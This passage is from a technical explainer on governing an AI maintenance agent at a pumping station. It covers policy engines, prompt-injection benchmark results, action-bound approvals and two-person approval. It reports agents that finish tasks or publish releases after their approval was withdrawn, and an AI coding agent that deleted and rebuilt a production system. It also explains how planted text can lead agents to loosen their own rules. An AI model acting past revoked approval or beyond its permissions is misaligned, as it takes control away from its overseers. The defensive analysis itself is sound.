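The solver can also compare two versions of a rule set. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a developer rewrites the rules that are supposed to stop interns from creating lists in a to-do-list program. The comparison shows that the new version would also stop an intern from viewing the lists he already owns. Such analyses took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

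In the same paper's speed tests, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. Most of its authors worked at Amazon, which has an interest in the result, and speed matters little for an agent that makes a few requests a day. The better reason to choose Cedar is that properties of its rules can be proved. Rego suits an owner who wants richer answers and is willing to rely more on testing. In either language, proving or testing the rules does not check whether the register's limit for pump 1 is correct.

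### Sorting requests by consequence

At the station, the agencies' sorting by impact, likelihood and reversibility could look like this:

| Kind of request | Example | If it goes wrong | Answer to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read copied data | Vibration history of pump 2 | The pumps are unaffected, but data may leak | Permit |
| Change a report | New chart of bearing temperatures | Someone restores the old chart | Permit and log |
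| Write a limited value | Flow setpoint on PLC-1 | An operator can restore the value but not a burst pipe | Permit after approval |
| Add code or a network path | Requests (b) and (c) | The code or connection may remain unnoticed | Permit after approval and further checks |
| Weaken a protection | Safety controller, rule file | Nothing may stop the next mistake | Deny |

"Reversible" has to mean that the physical effect can be undone. An operator can quickly return a setpoint to 50 litres per second, but that doesn't recover the water already lost from a burst main.

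Approving routine reads automatically leaves the supervisor with fewer requests to examine. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) call this risk-adaptive approval in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent systems in production use and 26 security plugins. None of the 21 systems used risk-adaptive approval. They report that RTBAS, a research system, used it in controlled experiments and stopped every targeted attack with only a 2% loss in the agent's usefulness.

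Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read the station's network layout and send messages outside can leak the layout. AgentCap lets whoever writes the rules forbid such pairs, and it checks every pair before the rules go into use. In a set of eight customer-service permissions, it classified all 28 pairs and found six that the rules prohibited. It also found a permission that no agent could obtain, because its prerequisites conflicted with another rule. The water company could use the same feature to stop the agent from holding write access to PLC-1 while the vendor's connection to GW-1 is open.

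### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers have tested such policy engines mainly on office work. In AgentDojo, a common benchmark, an agent handles banking, travel bookings, messages and calendars while attackers hide instructions in the material it reads. InjecAgent tests similar attacks aimed at direct harm or data theft. AgentDyn has longer and less predictable tasks, in which the agent must often follow legitimate instructions from outside sources. None of these benchmarks includes industrial equipment such as controllers or pumps.

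The systems differ in where their rules come from. In Progent, a language model writes a rule set for each task and proposes changes during it. For AgentCap, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the tools and tasks and froze them before the test. In ActGov, a model drafts the rules, a solver checks them and people review them. The rules don't change after that.

| System | Tested by | Benchmark and agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks lost, in percentage points |
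|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | Close to none |
| Progent | Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% and 0.8% | 6.2 |
| Progent | Zhang and colleagues | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% and 1.4% | 55.0 |
| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 3.1 |
| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 7.2 |
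| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% and 8.6% | 11.7 |
| ActGov | Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% and 0% | 12.3 |
| ActGov | Zhang and colleagues | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% and 0.7% | 16.7 |

The systems stopped most attacks in every test, but the amount of ordinary work they disrupted varied widely. Shi and colleagues found that Progent caused almost no lost work on AgentDojo. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on the same benchmark with GPT-4o, the agent completed 68% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 78% under AgentCap. They explain that Progent's generated rules often allowed only the values the model had expected at the start, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. That weakness would disrupt more work in AgentDyn, where the agent discovers much of what it needs during the task. Each team was testing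 its own system against a rival's, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

AgentCap with GPT-5.4 stopped all 949 attacks in a single run. If those attacks were a random sample, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, and a real attacker would keep adjusting the attack. With GPT-4o, some of the attacks that got past AgentCap were meant only to produce a misleading text reply, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others succeeded because the engine correctly applied rules that were incomplete. These attacks used a value that the rules did not restrict, or reached the agent through a field that the rules had failed to mark as untrusted.

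In one of Progent's tests, on the ASB benchmark, generated rules cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and hand-written rules that people had carefully refined cut it to zero. This is encouraging for a plant because a maintenance agent has a short list of devices and tasks, which engineers can cover by hand more easily than the open-ended work of an office assistant.

The checks add very little delay. In AgentCap, issuing a credential took a median of 0.07 milliseconds and verifying it took 0.08 milliseconds. Network traffic between the plant's machines would add more delay, and so would any call to a language model. Progent makes such calls to update its rules, and ActGov makes them to fill in some facts. For request (a), the wait for two people will be far longer than all of these delays.

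### Fixed rules or a second model

Many developers check the agent with a language model instead of fixed rules. Wang and colleagues rank ways of enforcing a policy by reliability. The least reliable is writing the policy into the agent's own instructions, because a planted instruction can contradict it. Even so, five of the 14 policy layers they counted in production systems worked this way. A second model that checks the agent's actions is somewhat better, but the text that misled the agent may mislead the checker too. Deterministic engines rank higher because no model takes part in the decision, and operating system restrictions rank highest.

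This ranking is based on how the mechanisms work, not on a direct trial. Shi and colleagues provide some experimental support. On AgentDojo, they compared Progent with three models trained to detect prompt injection, and the detectors missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. The detectors may do better on attacks that resemble their training data, but an owner cannot assume attackers will use those.

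A second model might catch problems that fixed rules miss. Wang and colleagues point out that some security decisions depend on meaning. Suppose a service report from last month describes a similar flow trial that ended with a damaged seal. A second model might flag request (a) because of that report, but no rule in the engine refers to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run.

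The company can use both if the second model can only make the answer stricter. The model may turn a permit into a request for approval, or an approval into a denial, but never the reverse. An attacker who deceived the model could delay the agent's work but could not use the model to gain access.

### Wrong facts, missing rules and bad values

The engine can make a wrong decision if its sources give it wrong information. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send a report only to the address listed in a trusted directory. If an attacker changes the directory, the program that checks the agent will follow its rule and let the report go to the wrong address. The same problem can occur at the station without an attacker. If a technician takes pump 2 apart without updating the operators' system, the engine will find the pump listed as available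 and pass request (a) on for approval.

A value can also satisfy every rule and still be physically unsafe. The register allows 35 litres per second, but on a day of heavy demand that flow may not keep enough water in the reservoir for firefighting. Rule 2 also doesn't limit how quickly the value changes, so a drop from 50 to 35 in one step could send a pressure wave down the main. An engineer can add a limit on the rate of change and a minimum reservoir level, but each addition covers only a danger that someone has already thought of. The safety controller must therefore stay independent of the policy engine and be able to stop the pumps regardless of how the agent obtained its permission.

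The agent might also reach a tool without passing through the check. Shi and colleagues warn that the version of Progent that sits between an agent and its external tools does not cover tools built into the agent. Agenra's engine runs in the same process as other code, and its barrier does not confine an agent that can run arbitrary code in that process. A plant should put the engine and the enforcement point on machines that the agent cannot log in to.

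Rules also become outdated as the plant and the agent change. Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for AgentDyn and 77% with no protection. Because the default was to deny, the mismatched rules blocked ordinary work rather than allowing attacks. However, staff may press for broad exceptions if the engine blocks their work every day.

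Outdated permissions are more dangerous than missing ones. If the company replaces pump 1 with a smaller model and nobody updates the register, the engine will keep accepting flows of up to 60 litres per second. The company could give every permission an expiry date, assign each one a named engineer who must review it before renewal, and require a review whenever equipment changes.

### Approving changes to the rules

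Any change that loosens the rules is itself an escalation. Progent uses an SMT solver to check whether the new rules allow any tool call that the old ones blocked. If not, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Every other change is an expansion and waits for approval. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person would have had few to review.

The protection this check provides depends on how policy expansions are approved. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results may lead Progent's update step to relax the rules. The solver will classify such a change as an expansion, but Progent can be set to accept all expansions automatically. Shi and colleagues used that setting as a worst case for their main results, in which 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person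 reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, none succeeded.

The station needs a slightly broader definition of expansion because its engine can also answer "permit after approval." Removing the duty engineer from rule 2 would remove a safeguard without adding any action the agent could eventually take. The company can rank the answers from least to most permissive as deny, permit after approval, and permit, with fewer approvers counting as more permissive. A change is then an expansion if any possible request would receive a more permissive answer than before.

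Narrowing an agent's privileges can also cause harm in a plant. If a new rule removes the agent's write access halfway through the trial, when the setpoint is at 35 litres per second, the agent can't raise the setpoint again. Any narrowing that affects a running task should therefore trigger an alert to an operator, who can restore the old setpoint by hand.

Limits on how often an agent may act make changes to its permissions harder to judge, a problem Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues address. Suppose the agent has two permissions, which the engine tries in order. The first allows one write to PLC-2, and the second allows one write to PLC-1. An administrator then widens the first to cover either controller. If the agent now writes to PLC-1, the engine uses up the widened permission. The agent can no longer write to PLC-2, so its planned work fails, but it can write to PLC-1 a second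 time, which the old rules prevented.

Agenra can certify that every sequence of calls the old rules permitted will still work under the new ones. In a test of 51 rule changes the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that did not. The certificate does not show that the new rules are safe. In one example, raising a limit from one message to two preserved all existing work but also let the agent send a second report, which the task was supposed to rule out.

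When the agent or an engineer proposes a change to the station's rules, a solver compares the old and new versions and lists examples of requests that the new version would treat more permissively. An engineer other than the proposer then decides whether to accept the change. The same procedure has to cover changes to the equipment register, the list of approvers and the table that assigns each tool to a consequence class.

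## Tying an approval to one exact action and a short time

A supervisor approves a request based on conditions at that moment, but the agent may act on the approval much later. In between, someone may rewrite the script the agent is about to run, tighten a rule or take a pump out of service. The approval, though given in good faith, then covers an action or conditions the supervisor never considered. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw and were already analysing it in file systems in the 1990s.

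The longer a decision about a machine waits, the more likely the machine is to change state in the meantime. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this happens from a factory's event log. Within a minute, it affected fewer than 1% of decisions, except when the decision came just as a machine became idle. Within an hour, it affected between 5% and 43%, depending on how the plant schedules its work. Another plant's rates will differ, but an hour is a realistic wait for request (a), which needs two busy people to approve it.

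### Approvals that covered the wrong action

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products in everyday use. All describe faults, since fixed, in which an approval did not match what the agent then did. In five, something changed after the approval: a script, a folder link, a configuration entry, a policy, or the setting that decides which program a command name refers to.

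In the other 12 advisories, nothing changed between approval and execution. The product had displayed or recorded the approval too loosely, so approving one command might also approve the same program with different arguments, in another folder or on another machine. Checking for changes just before execution would have missed all 12, which call for an approval tied to the exact action. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so the survey shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

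### Whether the agent notices a lost approval

An agent that noticed it had lost approval could stop. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows the number of runs, out of 36 per cell, in which the agent finished the task without valid approval.

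| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's cybersecurity filter blocked some runs. The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Notices worked much better, but in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the write before any notice could reach it.

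An agent can act on a withdrawn approval and still score well on an ordinary test. In three retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just before the agent's first change. Four of the models made the change anyway in all 12 runs, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

### Building the permission and using it up

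Request (a) leaves a range of values open. The agent can instead list the exact writes it plans, so that the approval covers only those: 40 litres per second, then 35, then back to 50. The supervisor and engineer approve the list, and each write gets its own permission in five steps.

1. Write the action in a standard form and compute its digest. A digest is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different code. The action has to include everything that affects the result, such as the device, the new value and the rate of change. If it runs a script, the script's contents belong in the digest as well as its name.
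2. Record the facts on which the approval rests. Each fact has a version number that goes up whenever the fact changes.
3. Issue a signed permission that works once and soon expires.
4. Recheck everything where the write happens. The enforcement point in front of PLC-1 computes the digest of the command it is about to send and compares it with the permission. It also reads the current versions and the clock, and checks whether anyone has revoked the approval.
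5. Use up the permission in the same operation as the write. If these were separate operations, two copies of a command could both pass before either had used up the permission.

The permission for the first write might look like this:

```
action:      PLC-1 flow setpoint, from 50 to 40 litres per second,
             at 1 litre per second per minute
digest:      computed from the action above
depends on:  pump 2 status, version 118 (available)
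             pump 1 limits, version 7 (30 to 60)
             rule file, version 41
valid:       10:00 to 10:30, one use
serial:      a random number, never issued before
```

The digest is useful only if it covers the same action the approvers saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a design in which a gateway that the agent cannot reach builds the approval message from the stored command. The approver's phone signs the digest of that command, and the gateway executes only the stored copy.

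A failed write should still use up the permission, as it does in the system of Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues. A command that seems to have timed out may have reached PLC-1, and a second attempt would then repeat it. Reading the value back shows whether the first command went through. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent on a real air-handling plant whose software reads back every value it writes. Before writing, the software also checks whether a person has recently changed anything, so the agent does not overwrite an operator's correction.

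*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested which parts of such a permission matter. A program changed the situation after approval so that 4,403 actions were no longer valid and 5,899 still were. Checking only at approval let every invalid action through. Binding the permission only to the action let 60.5% of them through, and binding it only to the surrounding state and authority let 39.0% through. Binding it to both stopped all of them without blocking any valid action.

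However, on a test suite written by other researchers, 25% of attacks still got past Shu's system because they exploited facts that its permission did not record. The station's permission has the same weakness. It does not record the reservoir's level, so the recheck would not detect that the reservoir was running low.

### Twenty-five minutes at the pumping station

Suppose each pump delivers 50 litres per second and the town draws 80. After the approval at 10:00, the agent spends 25 minutes recording vibration at the normal flow as a baseline for the trial. At 10:20, pump 2 trips, meaning its own protection shuts it off.

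| Time | At the station | Without the recheck | With the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Both pumps run and the reservoir gains 20 litres per second | The credential service issues the permission | The same, with pump 2's status at version 118 |
| 10:20 | Pump 2 trips and the reservoir starts losing 30 litres per second | The permission stays valid | The status changes to "unavailable", version 119 |
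| 10:25 | The agent sends the write | Signature, expiry and value all pass, and PLC-1 starts to slow pump 1 | The enforcement point refuses the write and gives the reason |
| 10:35 | Pump 2 is still off | Pump 1 delivers 40, so the reservoir loses 40 litres per second | Pump 1 delivers 50, so the loss stays at 30 |

Without the recheck, the reservoir drains a third faster, even though nobody attacked the station and the agent did exactly what two people had approved. The permission still had five minutes left, so the expiry time didn't prevent this. The supervisor could have revoked the permission, but was probably dealing with the pump.

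Suppose an operator restarts pump 2 at 10:23 and it is available again by 10:25. A check of that condition alone would pass, but a version check would still refuse because the version has moved on to 120. D'Agati and colleagues tested this pattern by pausing and resuming a simulated production line while a command waited. Gates that checked only the conditions released all 250 commands, while gates that also compared versions released none. Refusal is better at the station because the supervisor may want to know why pump 2 tripped before anyone slows pump 1.

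### When the approval and the device have different owners

The approval service records whether an approval is still live, and the enforcement point controls the write to PLC-1. Neither can lock the other's records while it works, so Santos-Grueiro links them with a reservation. Just before the write, the approval service checks the approval and issues a single-use reservation that covers only that exact change and expires within seconds. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same operation as the write.

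In 300 trials with approvals and support tickets in separate services, checking that the ticket was unchanged missed every withdrawn approval. Checking both services shortly before the write caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn just after the check. The reservation design stopped the write in both cases.

Santos-Grueiro also tested three services that each kept approvals and resources together. Rechecking only the resource before the write let through nine of 12 unauthorised changes. Checking the full approval in the same operation as the write blocked all 12 and still allowed all 12 authorised changes.

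An agent can continue its work after a refusal. In another test, agents fixed a software bug and tried to publish the fix after the owner had silently revoked approval for the live release. When the release service checked only the code, three of the models published anyway in all 12 runs. When it also checked the approval, none of the 12 live releases went through. In 11 of those runs, the agent published to a separately approved test area instead, as its instructions suggested.

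A reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it ends. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the write can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation is issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, the write can happen up to 11 seconds after issue, even if the supervisor revokes the approval after one second. A plant that cannot accept this delay could let the supervisor block writes directly at the enforcement point.

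With separate owners, a check can also mix evidence from different approvals. Suppose the supervisor approves a trial under version 7 of pump 1's limits. An engineer then issues version 8, and the supervisor approves the trial again but later withdraws that second approval. A careless check would find that the first approval is still live and that a record from the withdrawn approval matches version 8, even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro proposes marking each piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and requiring a complete set from a single approval. This fault appeared only in cases constructed for the study, not in the advisories.

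Santos-Grueiro also gives a machine-checked proof that no change goes through without a complete, current approval. The proof assumes that every write passes through the check and that the policy lists every relevant fact.

### An excavator that loses its permission mid-movement

All these checks end when the write happens, but a physical action can continue for minutes or hours. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a 30-tonne excavator that follows a language model's plans. The operator issues a mission contract that lists the permitted dump sites and movements and sets limits. The model proposes an action, and trusted software turns it into an exact motion. A one-use lease ties permission to that action, the motion, the contract and the machine's position. The software rechecks all four as the motion starts, then checks permission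 every 10 milliseconds until the motion ends.

The full system started no unauthorised motion in 552 attack cases and accepted all 120 legitimate requests. A weaker version let 120 attacks through. It made the same checks at approval, but at the start of the motion it checked only that the lease was authentic, unexpired and unused.

When the operator closed the dump site during a movement, a system that checked only at the start tipped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil there. With continuous checks, no soil fell on the site if it closed before dumping began, and at most 0.33 cubic metres fell if it closed later. Freezing the target position in mid-swing pushed the swing motor to its torque limit and made the machine swing back by 25 degrees, whereas a planned, gradual stop needed about three-quarters of that limit and caused almost no swing-back. The simulated machine paused while the software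 calculated the gradual stop, typically for 142 milliseconds, but a real excavator would keep moving during that time.

Several of these ideas carry over to the pumping station:

- Measured values need a tolerance. The excavator drifted slightly before every one of 52 delayed starts, so a demand for exactly the same position would have refused them all. Flow and pressure readings fluctuate in the same way.
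- The checks must continue during the trial, since pump 2 could also trip at 10:40, after a perfectly valid write.
- The return to 50 litres per second, already on the approved list, should be gradual, as the excavator's planned stop was.

The return to 50 needs an exemption, because a rule that forbids setpoint writes while pump 2 is unavailable would also block that return, just when the town needs the water. D'Agati and colleagues exempt stop commands from rechecks for a similar reason, and they let the operator, not the program sending the command, decide what counts as a stop. In their system, a stop also cancels earlier commands that are still waiting. A restart command went ahead after the stop in 238 of 330 trials without this feature, and in none with it.

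Other parts of the excavator design are harder to apply to a plant. Every command to the simulated excavator passes through one gateway, whereas plant operators can also change setpoints from their own screens. An excavator can usually stop safely when it loses permission, but a stopped pump may leave a town without water, so the plant's engineers have to choose a safe fallback for each kind of action.

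### The cost of expiry and repeated requests

A permission that expires too quickly blocks legitimate work. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, almost no reservations with a 100-millisecond lifetime succeeded when 16 parallel workers shared one client process, because the client alone typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation. The checks added less than a millisecond on average.

A fixed lifetime also doesn't account for how close the plant is to a limit. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) estimates the lifetime by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent rate of change, up to a maximum. If the reservoir is 0.6 metres above its minimum and the level has lately been changing by 0.01 metres a minute, the approval lasts at most 60 minutes. In five simulated computing systems, this method cut the share of approvals that had gone bad by the time they were used from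 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. In the one system where the paper compared the effect on performance, the method caused no loss, while a fixed deadline made performance clearly worse. The estimate assumes gradual change, so it would not have predicted the trip at 10:20.

If a permission expires and no recorded fact has changed, the credential service can cancel it and issue a replacement under the same approval, so staff don't have to review the same request again. The request goes back to the supervisor and engineer only if something has changed. The agent also has to request its permissions one at a time. In Santos-Grueiro's study, all five models sent two writes together that relied on the same version, and the first write invalidated the second.

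Version numbers that cover too much data cause needless refusals. D'Agati and colleagues found that a single version number for all plant data blocked 64% of valid commands when unrelated data changed 100 times a second. No valid commands were blocked when the facts each command relied on had separate version numbers. Even separate version numbers fail for a reading that changes constantly, such as pressure, so the permission should record whether the pressure is within its limit and ignore changes that don't cross it.

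### Controllers that cannot make the last check

A PLC runs its control loop in repeated cycles called scans. Any check outside the PLC uses a copy of its state, which may already be out of date. D'Agati and colleagues tested this with a simulated controller that an operator paused shortly after a command was sent. Commands checked only against a copy acted on the paused line in 567 of 1,100 trials. When the controller itself compared the version in the same scan that carried out the command, none did. The share depends on how the researchers timed the pauses, and they tested only software controllers.

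The station's engineers could add such a comparison to PLC-1's program. Its version counter must never repeat a value while a permission is live. The counter in the researchers' PLC program restarted after about 327 seconds, which would be far too soon for a permission that lasts 30 minutes. If the company cannot change PLC-1's program, the last check stays in the enforcement point and a short gap remains.

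A better PLC-1 would not close the gap completely either, because PLC-2 holds Pump 2's status and PLC-1 can only check a copy of it. The recheck is still worth having. If pump trips happen at random, shortening the gap from 25 minutes to a tenth of a second makes a trip during the gap 15,000 times less likely.

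## Approval by two people

Two-person approval requires two different authorised people to approve an action before it proceeds. For request (a), the shift supervisor and the duty engineer must both agree before the agent may write to PLC-1. Tying their approval to one exact action stops the agent from using it for another, but doesn't help if they approve a bad request.

### What the standards require

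The IEC 62443 term for this rule is dual approval. ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018), the American edition of the part on individual components, requires a component to enforce its users' permissions (CR 2.1). One of four enhancements that make this requirement stricter is dual approval for any action that could seriously affect the industrial process. ISA's example is a change to a setpoint of a critical process, which closely resembles request (a).

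The enhancements that apply depend on the security level, which describes the attacker a component should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker | What CR 2.1 adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | Basic enforcement of permissions |
| 2 | Simple means, few resources, general skills | Least privilege for all users, including software; an authorised role that sets what each role may do |
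| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of control systems | Supervisor override |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, high motivation | Dual approval |

Supervisor override lets a supervisor temporarily extend what an operator may do, so the operator can react to an emergency without logging in under another account. Part 3-3 of the standard, which covers whole control systems, has the same two enhancements at the same levels under SR 2.1.

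A plant built to level 3 can therefore meet the standard without dual approval. Higher levels are meant to protect against more skilled attackers, but even an unskilled attacker may be able to mislead an agent by planting one sentence in a service report. An owner should require dual approval for an agent's high-impact requests at every security level.

The wording leaves another gap because ISA's "users" include software processes and devices, and the dual-approval enhancement doesn't require the approvers to be human. NIST's control AC-3(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, is clearer because it requires approval by "two authorized individuals" for whichever commands the organisation selects. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. A related control, *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, applies the rule to system changes, where both people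 should have the skill to judge whether a change is correct.

ISA advises against dual approval where people must respond immediately to protect health, safety or the environment, such as in an emergency shutdown. An earlier version of NIST's control, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, likewise did not require dual authorization when an immediate response was needed for safety. In the current version, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk, so each plant has to decide which actions to exempt.

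A certified product may not support dual approval. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for a widely used supervisory control program, marks the product "Fail" for both supervisor override and dual approval. An assessment of CIP, a Linux platform for industrial equipment, lists both as "NA". Two products can't show how common the gap is, but they show why the station collects approvals in a separate service. PLC-1 doesn't have to support dual approval if the enforcement point in front of it refuses any write without a valid permission.

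### One approval, step by step

At the station, request (a) goes through six steps.

1. The policy engine looks up who is on duty as supervisor and as engineer. It counts people, not accounts, so one engineer with two accounts cannot approve twice. Anyone who told the agent to make the request is excluded as well, and a colleague takes their place.
2. The approval service contacts each person on a separate device. If both used the same workstation, a program in control of it could approve in both names.
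3. Each device shows the exact change, which the service builds from the stored request. The agent's own summary appears below it, marked as unverified.
4. Each device also shows current plant data from the operators' system. The agent cannot write to that system or choose which readings appear.
5. Each person decides before seeing the other's answer and signs the digest of the change with a personal key.
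6. The service checks that two different people have signed the same digest. A refusal from either one ends the request.

The screen might look like this:

```
CHANGE      PLC-1 flow setpoint, from 50 to 40 to 35,
            then back to 50 litres per second by 12:00
RATE        1 litre per second per minute

PLANT DATA  from the operators' system at 09:52
            pump 2:       running, 50 litres per second
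            town demand:  80 litres per second
            reservoir:    3.1 m (minimum 2.5 m)

UNVERIFIED  agent's reason: "Test whether a lower flow
            stops the cavitation in pump 1"
```

The supervisor can see that the two pumps would deliver 85 litres per second at the lowest point of the trial, 5 more than the town is using. If demand usually reaches 95 before noon, the reservoir will fall during the trial, and the supervisor might ask for a different time. The engineer might worry more about whether 35 litres per second is enough to keep pump 1 cool.

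It is better for the supervisor and the engineer to each approve the whole change, starting with the part they know best. If the supervisor were responsible only for the water supply and the engineer only for the pump, each part of the request would have only one checker.

The plant data can still mislead both approvers. If the level sensor in the reservoir sticks at 3.1 metres, two careful people will reach the same wrong conclusion. The service could show a second measurement that doesn't depend on that sensor, such as the difference between the water pumped in and the water drawn out over the past day.

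The approval service also needs an administrator to maintain the list of approvers. ISA notes that a system administrator should not automatically have an operator's privileges. By the same principle, the station's administrator should not be an approver, and a second person should confirm every change to the list.

### The arithmetic of a second approver

Suppose each person misses 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them.

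Real mistakes often have a common cause, such as a wrong limit in the equipment register or a long night shift. Reliability engineers describe this with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each person's misses comes from causes that affect everyone at once. With a miss rate m, the chance that both people miss a bad request is about

βm + ((1 − β)m)²

If each approver misses 10% of the requests they should reject, and a fifth of those misses share a cause, both approvers will miss about 2.6% of them (0.02 + 0.08²). Adding more approvers can't bring the rate below 2%, because the shared causes affect them too. Removing a shared cause, such as by correcting the register, may therefore help more than adding a third person.

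Requiring a second approver also makes delays more likely. If each person is reachable 90% of the time, both are reachable only 81% of the time. The company could train a third approver and accept approval from any two of the three.

| Rule | Enough people reachable | Bad requests approved, independent misses | Bad requests approved, a fifth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 10% | 10% |
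| Both of two people | 81% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Any two of three people | 97% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

The miss rate rises in the last row because all three people review the request and two approvals are enough even if the third person refuses. An agent could then use the third approver as a second chance after a refusal. The company can avoid this by calling the third person only when one of the others is unreachable and by ending the request if anyone refuses. Only two people then review each request, so the independent miss rate returns to 1% while availability stays at 97%.

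Suppose the agent makes five bad requests a year. At these rates, a single approver would let one through every two years on average. Two approvers would let one through every 20 years if their misses were independent, or every seven and a half years if a fifth of their misses shared a cause.

All of this assumes that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone, but they may be less careful because each can rely on the other. If each missed 32% of bad requests, two independent approvers would do no better than one careful person. If a fifth of the misses were shared, the same would be true at 27%. Hiding each person's answer until both have decided makes it harder to copy a colleague, but either can still assume that the other will look closely.

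### Measuring the approvers

Neither ISA's requirement nor NIST's control includes an estimate of how many mistakes a second approver catches. The company can estimate this itself by adding test requests with known faults to the queue, such as a flow below the pump's minimum or a trial scheduled for the hour of highest demand. The approval service marks these requests internally so that the credential service can never issue a permission for them. Staff should know that these tests happen but not when they will occur.

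Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often an approver misses a bad request. An approver who misses three of 30 test requests has a measured miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 27%. The requests that both approvers miss are more informative. If each person independently misses 10% of requests, the chance that both miss two or more of the same requests in a test of 30 is only about 4%, so two such cases would be a good reason to look for a shared cause.

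The results should lead to better screens and fewer requests, not blame. An approver who expects punishment for a miss may start refusing every request, and the station would then lose useful maintenance work.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, shows what can happen when an agent's changes don't need a second person's approval. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* recounts that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same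 permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although AWS would normally have required it.

Amazon denies that AI caused the outage and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in a single region. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. The newspaper described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. Engadget added Amazon's full reply to *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) on 21 February.

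The two accounts disagree about the cause, but together they show that an agent acted with an engineer's broad permissions and didn't need anyone else's approval. Kiro's default prompt doesn't provide a second opinion, since the engineer who started the agent is usually the one who answers it.

Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems customers use. Sherwood News quotes a longer list of safeguards, including training on AI-assisted troubleshooting and measures to protect resources. If the reviewer approves only the engineer's access, an agent could still decide to delete the environment an hour later. A reviewer who had to approve the exact command would have seen the word "delete". Amazon's reply does not include figures on whether peer review has reduced outages.

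After outages at Amazon's shop in March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced no new approval requirements and that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A second engineer who checked the advice against the same wiki would probably have approved it too, making the wiki a shared cause of both errors.

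### Human review at machine speed

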